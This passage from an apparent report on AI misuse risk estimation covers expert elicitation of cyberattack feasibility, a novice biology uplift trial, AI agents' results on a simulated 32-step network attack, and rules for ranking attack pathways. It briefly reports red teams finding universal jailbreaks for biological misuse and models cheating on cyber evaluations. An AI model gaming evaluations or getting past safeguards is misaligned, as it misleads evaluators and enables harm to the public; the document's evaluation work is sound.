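The success rate is hard to apply to a single target. It could mean that each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of working on any site, in which case an attacker who wants a particular shop can keep paying $5 per attempt until he gets in. It could also mean that only one site in ten has a weakness the agents can find. The cost per breach across the campaign is $50 either way, but in the second case an attacker could spend $5,000 on one of the other nine sites without getting in. Telling these cases apart would require rerunning the agents on the sites where they failed.

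## Estimating feasibility with expert judgement

The Google survey priced each phase of an attack but left out how often each phase succeeds. Success rates are hard to find because attackers rarely publish their failures. SaferAI asks experts to estimate these probabilities. In December 2025 it published a method for doing so and applied it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

### Four numbers for each scenario

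Murray and colleagues calculate the harm to expect from one scenario in a year as follows:

expected annual harm = number of actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

The probability of success is the pathway's feasibility, and experts estimate each step on the assumption that the previous one has worked.

Suppose 200 gangs each attack 10 small companies a year, 5% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $100,000 (all figures are invented). That makes 2,000 attacks, 100 successes and $10 million of harm. Now suppose an AI model attracts 10% more gangs, lets each gang make 50% more attacks, raises the success rate from 5% to 6%, and adds 10% to the harm per success. The total harm more than doubles, to about $21.8 million. An evaluator who measured only the success rate would have found a 20% increase.

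The four numbers also affect one another. If attacks become easier, more people will try them, and the newcomers may be less skilled than existing attackers. SaferAI acknowledges that it doesn't model the link between the probability of success and the number of actors, so its formula is open to Cox's objection to multiplying averages.

The steps are tactics from MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue. SaferAI includes a tactic only if failing at it would end the attack. It sometimes treats research on the target as certain to succeed, because an attacker who fails at that never starts the attack, so the failure is counted as a lower number of attempts.

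### Asking the experts

SaferAI uses a procedure called IDEA, which stands for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate. It is a version of the Delphi method, in which experts make estimates separately, see one another's reasoning and then revise.

For the scenario of ransomware against a small company, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert first worked alone and answered every question with the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lay within the range. The experts then met online for a discussion led by experienced forecasters. Afterwards they made a second set of estimates on their own, without having to agree, and SaferAI combined this second set.

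In discussion, experts raised constraints that no test of hacking skill would reveal. Some argued that the main barrier to joining a ransomware operation isn't technical, since the LockBit gang had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Some doubted that gangs would want to launch many more attacks, because that might attract attention. Others pointed out that a larger ransom demand can put the victim out of business.

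The process is slow. This one scenario has ten factors, and the experts had to estimate each at five levels of AI capability, which makes 50 sets of estimates per round. To save work, SaferAI doesn't ask about steps that already succeed at least 85% of the time. Skipping one such step is reasonable because its success rate could rise by at most 18%, but skipping several can hide a large effect. Three steps at 85% all succeed only 61% of the time, so an AI model that made all three certain would make the attack 63% more likely to succeed without changing SaferAI's estimate.

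### Tying estimates to the hardest task

Gathering the experts again for every new AI model would be impractical, so SaferAI shows them a task from a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, and asks what would happen if this were the hardest task a model could do. Such a model would solve this task and all easier ones more than nine times in ten, and mostly fail at harder ones. The experts might then estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to the model would be to get into a company's network.

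Repeating the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a rough curve relating benchmark performance to the probability of getting in. When a new model appears, an analyst can look up its benchmark score and read the estimate off the curve. The experts can also consider models that don't exist yet, which is impossible in an experiment.

The cyber study uses two benchmarks. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. It has no natural ranking by difficulty, so SaferAI had a language model rank the tasks in several ways and combined the results.

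Real models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. The best BountyBench result that Murray and colleagues knew of came from a model that solved five tasks, which SaferAI ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, from easiest to hardest. Under SaferAI's rule for converting such results, which adds up the ranks, the model counted as able to do the easiest 14 tasks. It had solved two of those 14, plus three much harder ones. The experts were therefore estimating the effect of a model with quite different strengths from the real one.

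### From ranges to a total

Suppose an expert thinks a successful attack most likely costs the victim $100,000, but that the figure could be as low as $50,000 or as high as $1 million. For quantities like this, SaferAI uses a distribution whose average is

(lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

If the expert's range covers all possible values, the average is about $242,000, more than twice the best guess. Multiplying best guesses together would therefore seriously underestimate the harm whenever the ranges extend much further upwards than downwards. (SaferAI adjusts the limits to match the expert's stated confidence, which this example skips.)

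SaferAI runs a *Monte Carlo simulation* to show how uncertainty in the factors affects the total harm. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and calculates the total harm. It repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible totals.

Drawing all the values in each sample from one expert preserves the links between that expert's answers. Suppose two experts estimate the chance that a burglary succeeds. One imagines a quiet burglar, who gets in 30% of the time and then gets away 90% of the time, for an overall estimate of 27%. The other imagines a noisy burglar, who gets in 80% of the time and then gets away 20% of the time, for an overall estimate of 16%. Sampling one expert at a time gives an average of 21.5%. Averaging the experts' answers for each step and then multiplying gives 55% × 55%, or about 30%, which is higher than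 either expert's estimate.

The spread represents the experts' uncertainty about average harm, not how much harm varies from one attack to the next, so a government can't use it to estimate how likely an exceptionally bad year is. Murray and colleagues expect their method to underestimate risk where a few enormous attacks cause much of the damage, and they recommend modelling those attacks separately.

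### What the cyber study found

Human experts estimated AI's effect for only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented cybersecurity experts, and a human expert checked its answers for implausible values. The researchers assume that attackers have unrestricted access to a model, and they define "current" AI by the best benchmark results they had in October 2025, which are now a year old.

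Current AI raised the estimated harm in seven scenarios. The largest proportional increase was in phishing by amateurs, where the simulated experts cited AI's ability to personalise messages and collect information about targets. Estimated harm fell for espionage and for ransomware against large companies. Estimated harm was higher still when the study assumed a model that could do every task in both benchmarks.

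None of the four factors was the main cause of the increases in every scenario, so it is worth separating them. For data theft using purchased passwords, for example, AI did not raise the estimated chance that an attempt would succeed, but the number of attacks had one of the two largest increases of any scenario, and total harm rose.

The paired scenarios provided mixed evidence on whether AI helps attackers move on to larger targets. The study found no clear sign of this for ransomware. For infrastructure sabotage, the number of attackers targeting large facilities rose relative to the number targeting small ones, but successful attacks on large facilities increased less.

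Murray and colleagues call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions, but they think the results could still be useful for relative comparisons, such as deciding which risks to prioritise. The two scenarios in which harm fell show that comparisons can be unreliable too. The simulated experts' answers included a plausible reason for a decrease, which is that AI tools might get in skilled attackers' way. However, their ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline, which alone can lower the average.

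In the earlier example, the baseline range of $50,000 to $1 million gave an average of $242,000. Suppose a simulated expert raises the best guess from $100,000 to $110,000 but narrows the range to between $80,000 and $200,000. The average falls to $120,000, so AI appears to have halved the harm even though the best guess rose by 10%. This effect is largest for scenarios with lopsided baseline ranges, so it could change the order of a ranking as well as the size of the estimates.

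### Simulated experts and human ones

Both human and simulated experts gave estimates for the small-company ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower than the human estimates, by up to 70%.

Three of the four factors in SaferAI's formula are quantities, so these gaps multiply. If the simulated experts' estimates were half as high as the human experts' for all three, their total would be one eighth as high. In the study, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times larger than the simulated ones. An analyst should therefore not compare human estimates for one scenario with simulated estimates for the others, because the scenario might rank first only because human experts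 assessed it.

The simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the human experts did. That could mean they were right, but five roles played by one language model are probably not five independent opinions. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder task than for an easier one, which is inconsistent if the hypothetical model can do both. The human experts made mistakes too. One apparently ignored the baseline for attackers without AI and gave an estimate for attackers with AI that was a third of it. Another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty.

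### A reviewer and three false estimates

SaferAI also tested whether expert review catches errors in the baseline. Murray and colleagues took twelve probabilities, changed three of them, and rewrote the reasons to match. They then asked a cybersecurity expert to review all twelve, warning him that some values might be false.

| Attack phase | Original estimate | False estimate | Reviewer's response |
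|---|---|---|---|
| Running malicious code | 50% | 85% | Probably a little high, perhaps 60% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | 90% | A little high |
| Collecting data | 90% | 25% | Unlikely to be a significant obstacle |

The reviewer disagreed with all three false estimates in the right direction, and Murray and colleagues conclude that the process works as planned, at least for cyber risks. One reviewer is weak evidence for that conclusion. The paper reproduces his comments on only the three false estimates, so a reader can't tell how many of the nine genuine ones he also disputed. A reviewer who objected to six of the twelve at random would object to all three false ones about 9% of the time, and one who objected to everything would always do so.

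The errors were also large (20 to 65 percentage points), and the reviewer knew to look for them. A better test would use several reviewers, include some smaller errors, and report how often the reviewers rejected genuine estimates. Even then, it would show only that reviewers agree with SaferAI's original figures, and SaferAI marks the sources for these three figures as weak.

### Probability or cost

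Google DeepMind's framework identifies bottlenecks as the phases that take the most resources, while SaferAI looks for steps that are likely to fail. Murray and colleagues prefer probability to cost because it applies to more kinds of risk and is easier to define and combine, whereas cost requires converting between time, money and knowledge. SaferAI still considers cost when estimating how many attempts attackers will make, and accepts that cost may give a simpler measure of uplift.

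Probability is easier to combine, but it isn't well defined without a stated limit on the attacker's time and money. The burglar might have a 10% chance of opening the strongroom in one night and a 60% chance in a month. SaferAI partly deals with this by describing each actor's resources. Its amateur phisher, for example, has several days and at most $1,000.

The two measures can also point to different bottlenecks. If the burglar spends three weeks watching the building and always learns what he needs, watching accounts for most of his cost but none of his risk of failure. An AI model that did the watching would not change the success rate of each attempt. The benefit would appear in SaferAI's formula only if he used the saved time to burgle more buildings. To rank pathways by cost per success, an evaluator needs both measures, and should ask experts separately for the chance of success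 at a stated budget and for what the attempt would cost.

### How finely to divide an attack

Smaller steps are easier to think about and to match to a benchmark, and they show where a safeguard would help. But every split requires someone to list the ways of completing a step, and the list may be incomplete.

Suppose an expert who has studied many burglaries estimates that burglars get into a certain kind of building 60% of the time. An analyst then breaks the estimate down by route and finds that the door works 40% of the time and a window 20%. If a burglar can try both, and the chances are independent, he gets in 52% of the time. The missing eight percentage points could come from routes the expert had in mind but didn't name, such as skylights or careless cleaners. Engineers often add an allowance for unlisted routes, called a *leak term*. SaferAI leaves it out for simplicity, which in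 effect treats those routes as impossible.

Splitting a pathway into more steps that must all succeed also gives small errors more chances to multiply. In the ten-step plan considered earlier, an expert who cautiously estimated 90% for each step when the true figure was 95% would underestimate the plan's chance of success by 25 percentage points. Random errors would partly cancel out, but a consistent tendency to guess low would not. An expert may also imagine a quiet burglar at one step and a noisy one at the next, and sampling from one expert at a time can't fix that inconsistency.

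SaferAI stops splitting a step when it thinks an expert can estimate it. It leaves out steps that help the attacker but aren't essential, and tries not to count the same cause of failure twice. These rules are sensible, and an analyst could also check the result by asking the experts for the probability of the whole attack and comparing it with the product of the step probabilities. If the two differ widely, the analyst should find out why before using either.

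### Steps that share a cause

Suppose half of all burglars are skilled and succeed at each of two steps 90% of the time, while the other half succeed at each step only 10% of the time. The average success rate at each step is 50%, so an analyst who treated the steps as independent would expect 25% of burglars to complete both. The correct figure is 41%, because nine out of ten burglars who get past the first step are skilled, so those who reach the second step succeed at it 82% of the time.

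SaferAI tells experts to assume that the previous step has worked, which is meant to produce the 82%. This depends on the experts noticing that the remaining attackers are better than average, which becomes harder to keep in mind with each step.

An analyst can do this reasoning explicitly with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which arrows connect each uncertain quantity to those it affects, with probabilities attached. In the burglary example, an arrow would run from skill to each step, and a burglar's success at the first step would raise the probability that he is skilled from 50% to 90%. SaferAI represents its scenarios as Bayesian networks, but simplifies them so much that an analyst can't use them to infer success at one tactic from success at another.

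In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) at UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity propose using Bayesian networks more broadly, to help decide when the cyber risk from an AI system becomes unacceptable. The networks would combine benchmark results with other evidence, such as tests by people trying to make a model misbehave, and analysts would update them as new information arrived. The paper illustrates the approach with phishing, breaking down findings about AI's effects into measurable variables and recombining these into an estimate of risk. It does not propose a single definitive threshold.

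Phishing is a good choice because SaferAI found its largest increase with current AI there, but had to base its estimates on Cybench and BountyBench, neither of which tests whether a model can deceive people. Jackson and colleagues directly examine how realistic AI-written messages are, how well AI can target them, and how much of the work it can automate. They also consider AI-enabled countermeasures, whereas SaferAI's initial models leave out how defenders might respond.

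A fuller network also needs more probabilities. If an outcome depends on three yes-or-no causes, it may need a separate probability for each of their eight combinations, and ten causes have 1,024 combinations. Where no measurements exist, those probabilities have to come from experts too, or from simplifying assumptions like SaferAI's.

### Disagreement about stronger models

In Murray and colleagues' ransomware scenario, the nine experts disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder, while their disagreement about probabilities stayed about the same. One possible reason is that probabilities can't go above 100%, while estimates of how many people will take up cybercrime have no comparable limit.

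The harder tasks represent more capable AI models, so the estimates are least reliable for the models evaluators are likely to worry about most. Better benchmarks might reduce some of the disagreement, but even a perfect test of hacking ability would not show how many new gangs will form or how many attacks they will risk.

The ranges experts give only partly indicate whose estimates to trust. Some experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, but for others the two were almost unrelated. SaferAI weights every expert equally, so one confident outlier can have a large effect on the average total.

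When several experts have assessed every pathway, an evaluator could rank the pathways separately using each expert's estimates. If phishing comes first in eight of nine rankings, the evaluator can start there even though the experts disagree about the size of the risk. If the top pathway differs between experts, the next step is to find which estimate causes the difference. If it is the number of attackers, evidence about criminals would be more useful than another test of the model.

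## Measuring how much AI changes a step

SaferAI had to ask experts how much AI would help at each step. For some steps, evaluators can measure this instead. They can test the model alone, hire specialists to try to get dangerous help from it, or run a trial in which some people have the model and others don't.

### Three kinds of evidence

Suppose a developer wants to measure how much its phone app would help a burglar open a strongroom. It could test how many of a thousand locks the app can identify from photographs. It could pay a locksmith to spend a week trying to open a strongroom using the app. Or it could give the app to 75 amateurs and only the internet to another 75, then count how many in each group open the door.

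A developer can cheaply repeat an automated test for every new version of a model, but the score measures the model's performance, not how well a person would carry out the step with its help. Automated tests come closest to measuring a step when the model can carry out the whole step itself, as an AI agent can in a computer network.

The locksmith is doing *expert red-teaming*, in which specialists play the attacker. If he succeeds, the developer knows that the step is possible with the app, but not how often an amateur would manage it. Red-teaming can also measure how long it takes to get past a model's safeguards. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes searches for a *universal jailbreak*, a method that gets a model to answer a wide range of forbidden requests. Finding one for biological misuse took 10 minutes of expert work on one model and more than seven hours on another released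 six months later. An analyst can use those figures as the time a skilled attacker needs for the step. A novice would probably need far longer, unless somebody had already published the method.

Only the trial with amateurs directly measures uplift, because it includes people who don't have the app. But if few people in either group open the door, we may learn very little from it about how much the app helps.

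### A trial with 153 novices

The laboratory trial that CSIS cites had this problem. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use frontier AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use, but they could attempt each task as often as they liked. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological requests.

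The main measure was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five with only the internet (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% would succeed with the internet and 40.4% with AI. In a separate survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% for the internet group and 27% for the AI group. The tasks were much harder than either the planners or the survey respondents expected. With so few successes, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The survey prediction for the AI group was about five times too high, which is a reason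 for caution about expert elicitation.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five of the trial's tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the earlier one by coincidence.) They put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%. They added this *post-hoc* analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they had planned.

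Applying the factor of 1.4 separately to each of three consecutive tasks would be a mistake. It would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.9, whereas the model's estimate for the core sequence is 1.32.

The intermediate steps showed clearer signs that AI helped, which an evaluator looking only at final completion rates would have missed. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. On the core task that most people completed, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, and the AI group finished about six days sooner.

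### From a plan to a finished pathway

UK AISI's figure for written plans, 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol (interval 2.8 to 7.9), looks far more alarming. Graders scored the protocols out of ten, and a score below five meant an essential component was missing. UK AISI also checked some protocols in a laboratory.

The figures 4.7 and 1.4 differ partly because the first is a ratio of odds and the second a ratio of probabilities. The two kinds of ratio are nearly equal when success is rare, but if half the internet group wrote a feasible protocol, an odds ratio of 4.7 would put the AI group's success rate at 82%, only 1.6 times as high. An analyst therefore needs the internet group's success rate before using the 4.7 in a pathway.

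Even if AI really does make planning four times as likely to succeed, the pathway as a whole may not improve as much. The probabilities of the steps multiply, so the pathway becomes four times as likely to succeed only if the later steps go as well as before. They may go worse, because a model can help less capable people get through planning.

Suppose 10 novices in 100 can write a workable plan unaided, and half of those can carry it out, which gives 5 successes. With a model, 34 write a workable plan. The original 10 still produce 5 successes, but only 1 in 50 of the other 24 has the practical skill, which adds about half a success. Planning has improved by a factor of 3.4 and completion by a factor of 1.1. (These figures are invented.)

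Retries can also shrink the advantage, because a person who fails to write a good plan at first may succeed a few days later. Participants in the laboratory trial had eight weeks to retry.

The trial offers some evidence of where AI stopped helping. On one task, the AI group asked for materials sooner than the internet group but chose the correct ones at a similar rate, because the models often gave wrong answers. A novice may not know enough to doubt a confident wrong answer that an expert might catch. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which makes sense if they needed to see somebody doing the work.

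Some participants may also have used the models poorly. Four in ten never uploaded a photograph to a model. UK AISI says that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link on the one task with enough successes to check. Neither finding shows whether heavier use causes success, since people who are making progress may have more to ask about.

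The participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which made the trial easier than a real attempt in that respect. They also did the tasks separately and didn't have to combine them into one project. The 5.2% and 6.6% are therefore not estimates of anyone's chance of completing a real pathway.

The age of the models further limits the conclusion. The trial ended in August 2025, and most of its models date from the first half of that year. Later models may make fewer of the mistakes that held the AI group back, and users may have become better at getting help from them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to the trial's models and participants, so an evaluator can't use it as a ceiling for a model released this year.

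### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

In cybersecurity, a model can do much more of the work itself. UK AISI built a *cyber range* (a practice network) called "The Last Ones", which simulates a corporate network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's model was the first to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts in April 2026. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the same model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts. In July, CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment with UK AISI in which the open-weight Kimi K3 finished in 1 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 and 7 of 10 for the two best closed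 models.

Ten attempts leave a lot of room for luck, as the standard 95% intervals for these counts show:

| Model | Published | Finished | True rate could plausibly be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
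| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |

If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still come out ahead by this much about 18% of the time by chance. But the newer version also finished a second range in 3 of 10 attempts, where the earlier one had never succeeded, which suggests a real improvement. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* attributes some of the public disagreement about the model to the difference between versions, because people who had seen results for the earlier one reasonably thought the model was about as good as GPT-5.5. Evaluators should therefore report the exact version of the model they tested.

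Evaluators often also report the average number of steps completed. This average is useful for comparing models that never finish, but it isn't the probability of finishing. The earlier Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%, and finished 30% of the time. Kimi K3 averaged 17 and still finished once. It can also be hard to interpret where a model stops. UK AISI notes that a model might stall because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it has lost track of a long plan. An attacker who could take over for ten minutes might solve the second problem but not the first.

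Models look more capable on single-skill tests than in long attacks. In April, Mythos Preview solved 73% of UK AISI's expert-level hacking puzzles, which each test one skill, but finished fewer than a third of its attacks on the network.

Scores also depend on how much compute evaluators let a model use. AISI usually limits its shorter tasks to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and acknowledges that this understates the newest models' abilities. It allows 100 million tokens on the 32-step network and expects that a higher limit would raise scores further. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tracks how many of nine milestones on the same network a model reaches as it uses more tokens.

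Evaluations can also overstate what a model can do. In July 2026, AISI announced that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so evaluators should read the record of a run before counting it as a success.

### What an undefended network leaves out

The 32-step network has no staff watching it and no defensive software, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alert. In a real company, each easily detected step gives somebody a chance to notice the intruder and shut them out.

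Suppose a model finishes 60% of its attempts on the undefended network, and that each of the 32 steps carries a 3% chance of an alarm that ends the attack. The chance of avoiding every alarm is about 38%, so the model would finish about 23% of its attempts. With a 10% chance of an alarm at each step, it would finish about 2%. These probabilities are invented, and a model instructed to stay quiet might set off fewer alarms. But the undefended result alone isn't enough to determine which figure is closer to the model's success rate on a defended network.

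Two other features make the range easier than many real targets. Its designers built in a route to the goal, which a well-maintained network might not have. The model also starts with access to the network, so the test skips several early phases of the attack chain, including breaking in.

Two OpenAI models took over AISI's later, hardened network, which removes some of these doubts. But that network had no human defenders either, so neither test can show whether a model would finish before someone stopped it.

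### The time-cost curve

Every participant in the laboratory trial had the same eight weeks, but real attackers differ in how long they will keep trying. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues includes a way to account for this.

Its *time-cost curve* gives the probability that a novice succeeds after spending a given amount of time. A second curve, which they call *willingness to pay*, describes how much time novices are prepared to spend. To get the yearly risk, an analyst combines the two:

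risk = attempts per year × damage per success × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *p*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how common it is for an attempt to last that long. The integral is the average chance of success over all attempts. The analyst calculates the risk with the assistant and without it, and the difference is the assistant's uplift. (The printed formula for the case without an assistant contains the curve for an assistant without safeguards, which must be a slip, because the definitions call for the baseline curve.)

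An invented example shows how the calculation works:

| Time the novice will spend | Share of attempts | Success without the assistant | Success with an unprotected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 months | 30% | 1% | 4% |
| 12 months | 10% | 10% | 20% |

Of 1,000 attempts, 13 succeed without the assistant and 32 succeed with it. The most persistent tenth of the novices account for most of the successes in both cases. If every novice gave up after a month, the assistant would not increase the number of successes.

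The model treats safeguards as lost time. The developer pays a red team to get answers past the safeguards, records how long each answer takes, and shifts the time-cost curve to the right by that amount. Suppose the safeguards delay every user by two months. The three-month novices then have one useful month, and none of them succeed. The twelve-month novices have ten useful months, and perhaps 18% succeed. That leaves 18 successes, 5 more than without the assistant.

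This calculation assumes that novices keep using the assistant even when they struggle with its safeguards. But the three-month group would do better without it. 3 of them would then succeed, and the assistant's uplift would be 8 instead of 5. A cautious analyst should let each group use whichever method works better for it.

Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters. They also assume that the assistant changes only the time each attempt takes, not the number of attempts. This may be too simple. In the laboratory trial, a larger share of the AI group started each task, so making it easier to start might attract more people in real life. But the group's belief that AI was helping fell between the second week and the eighth, and a similar loss of confidence might lead some attackers to quit sooner.

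The trial's 39 sessions add up to 156 hours, so each group's completion rate is roughly one point on that group's curve. The two points are close together, and both are uncertain. The AI group moved through the intermediate steps faster, which gives some reason to suspect that the curves separate later, but only a longer trial could confirm it.

### Turning a test result into an estimate

To use a test result in a pathway, an analyst should start from the step's baseline and apply the change in the units the researchers used. The estimate's range has to cover more than sampling error, because the test differs from the real step and the model being assessed may be newer than the one in the study.

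For a laboratory stage like the trial's core sequence, the internet group's 6.6% is a reasonable baseline. Multiplying it by the pooled estimate of 1.32 gives a best guess of about 9%, and multiplying it by that estimate's lower limit of 0.69 gives about 5%. For the upper end, the analyst could assume that a current model improves people's practical work as much as UK AISI found models improved their protocol writing. That would multiply the odds by 4.7, raising 6.6% to about 25%. I would use the whole range from 5% to 25%, and would not treat 25% as a hard limit for models much stronger than those in either study.

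AI often changes the cost of a cyber step. A full-length run on the 32-step network cost UK AISI about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost only $1.19, but it didn't get as far as either, so its lower cost doesn't mean it was better value.

Suppose a gang spends $10,000 on an attack: $2,000 for access to a company's network, $5,000 for a specialist who reliably takes it over, and $3,000 to collect and launder the ransom. It then replaces the specialist with a model that costs $100 a run and succeeds 6 times in 10. If the gang can rerun the model on the same network until it works, a takeover costs about $170 on average and the whole attack about $5,200. Across the interval of 26% to 88% for the success rate, the total stays between about $5,100 and $5,400.

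But if each failed run alerts the company and locks the gang out, the gang has to buy new access every time. The total is then about $6,500, with a range of $5,400 to $11,000 over the same interval, which is more than the gang paid with the specialist. The evaluator should report the full range of $5,100 to $11,000 unless there is evidence about what happens after a failed run. A few runs on a network where an alarm ends the attempt would narrow that range more than another fifty on an undefended network.

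## Combining cost, feasibility and harm into a ranking

Once an analyst has estimated the cost, chance of success and effect of AI for each pathway, they still have to choose a rule for ranking the pathways. Sensible rules can put different pathways first even with the same estimates.

### A payment-fraud gang

A gang wants companies to send money to accounts it controls. It can send the same crude message to thousands of companies (A), send tailored messages to particular people (B), or spend months inside one company's network and then divert a large payment (C). Approaching one company counts as one attempt. All figures in this example are invented.

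| Pathway | Cost per attempt | Chance of success | Gain per success | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A before AI | $10 | 0.1% | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| B before AI | $400 | 2% | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| C before AI | $60,000 | 10% | $1,000,000 | $600,000 |
| A with AI | $8 | 0.1% | $20,000 | $8,000 |
| B with AI | $40 | 2% | $50,000 | $2,000 |
| C with AI | $30,000 | 15% | $1,000,000 | $200,000 |

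### Four ways to sort the list

*Cost per attempt* shows who can afford to try. A ranks first on this measure with or without AI. The change in C is more interesting, because AI lets a gang with $40,000 attempt a long intrusion, which it could not do before.

*Cost per success* measures how cheaply an attacker can cause one incident. It works well when all pathways lead to the same harm. Here it counts a $20,000 payment and a $1 million payment as equal successes, although a fraudster would value the larger one more.

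The *return on a fixed budget* shows which pathway a gang that wants money is likely to choose. Before AI, a gang with $60,000 to spend could expect six successes from A, worth $120,000, or three from B, worth $150,000. The same money would buy one attempt at C, worth $100,000 on average but with a 90% chance of getting nothing. B was therefore the most profitable pathway even before AI, when A was the cheapest per success. With AI, the same budget brings in $150,000 from A, $1.5 million from B and an average of $300,000 from C.

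A fuller version of this rule subtracts the cost of the attempt and the risk of punishment. Jürgenson and Willemson, in *Processing Multi-Parameter Attacktrees with Estimated Parameter Values*, calculate an attacker's outcome as

outcome = *p* × (gain − *π*ₛ) − (1 − *p*) × *π*ᶠ − cost

where *p* is the chance of success, and *π*ₛ and *π*ᶠ are the penalties to expect after a success and after a failure. At an OR node, their attacker takes the branch with the highest outcome. Ignoring penalties, one attempt at C with AI is worth $120,000 to the gang and one attempt at B is worth $960, so this rule would pick C. But the gang could make 750 attempts at B for the price of one at C, and together they would be worth $720,000. The rule suits an attacker who gets only one attempt. For a gang that can keep trying, the analyst should compare equal budgets.

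Returns also offer a quick way to check whether the estimates are believable. In their study of AI-assisted cyberattacks, SaferAI's researchers estimated that a ten-person ransomware gang would collect $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or about $150,000 per member after costs. That is plausible for skilled criminals, but a result of $50 or $50 million would have led the researchers to recheck their inputs.

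The attacker's gain is a poor substitute for *expected harm to others* when ranking pathways by the damage they do. Cremonini and Martini, in *Evaluating Information Security Investments from Attackers Perspective*, call equating the two "often a gross simplification". In SaferAI's calculation, a successful ransomware attack earns the gang $165,000 and costs society $800,000. The gap is wider for spam, which a ranking by criminals' earnings would place far too low. Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimate that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertise take in about $200 million worldwide. Another version of the work, Reiley and Rao's *The Economics of Spam*, puts the loss at $100 for every $1 of spammer profit, about three times the ratio for car theft.

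Suppose each success costs the gang's victims $25,000 through A, $60,000 through B and $5 million through C. C's figure is the highest because a company that finds an intruder in its network may have to rebuild its systems. Before AI, the gang could spend its $60,000 to cause expected harm of $150,000 through A, $180,000 through B or $500,000 through C. With AI, the expected harm is $187,500 through A, $1.8 million through B or $1.5 million through C.

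| Rule | Use it to find out | First before AI | First with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt | Who can afford to try | A | A |
| Cost per success | How cheaply someone can cause one incident | A | B |
| Return on $60,000 | Where a gang that wants money will go | B | B |
| Expected harm from $60,000 | Which pathway hurts others most | C | B |

The last row compares the pathways by how much harm one gang would cause if it spent its whole budget on just one of them. The harm to a whole country also depends on how many attempts are made at each pathway, which depends on how profitable that pathway is (Cox's objection again).

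### What an evaluator could miss

An evaluator might test only C, because it involves the most expertise and the largest sums. They would find that AI had cut C's cost per success to a third, which is worrying, but they would miss the tenfold fall in the cost of B, which is now the gang's cheapest pathway.

Testing B might not be enough either. AI changes only the cost of writing B's messages. Their success rate is 2% with or without AI, so a study of how often people fall for them would find no uplift.

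The "cost differential score" that Rodriguez and colleagues propose would show this, and they suggest giving priority to areas with higher scores. If the score were the factor by which cost per success falls, B would get 10, C would get 3 and A would get 1.25. But a high score doesn't mean an attack has become worthwhile. A theft of $1 million whose cost per success fell from $50 million to $5 million would also score 10, but it would still lose money. An evaluator should look at the new cost as well as the size of the fall.

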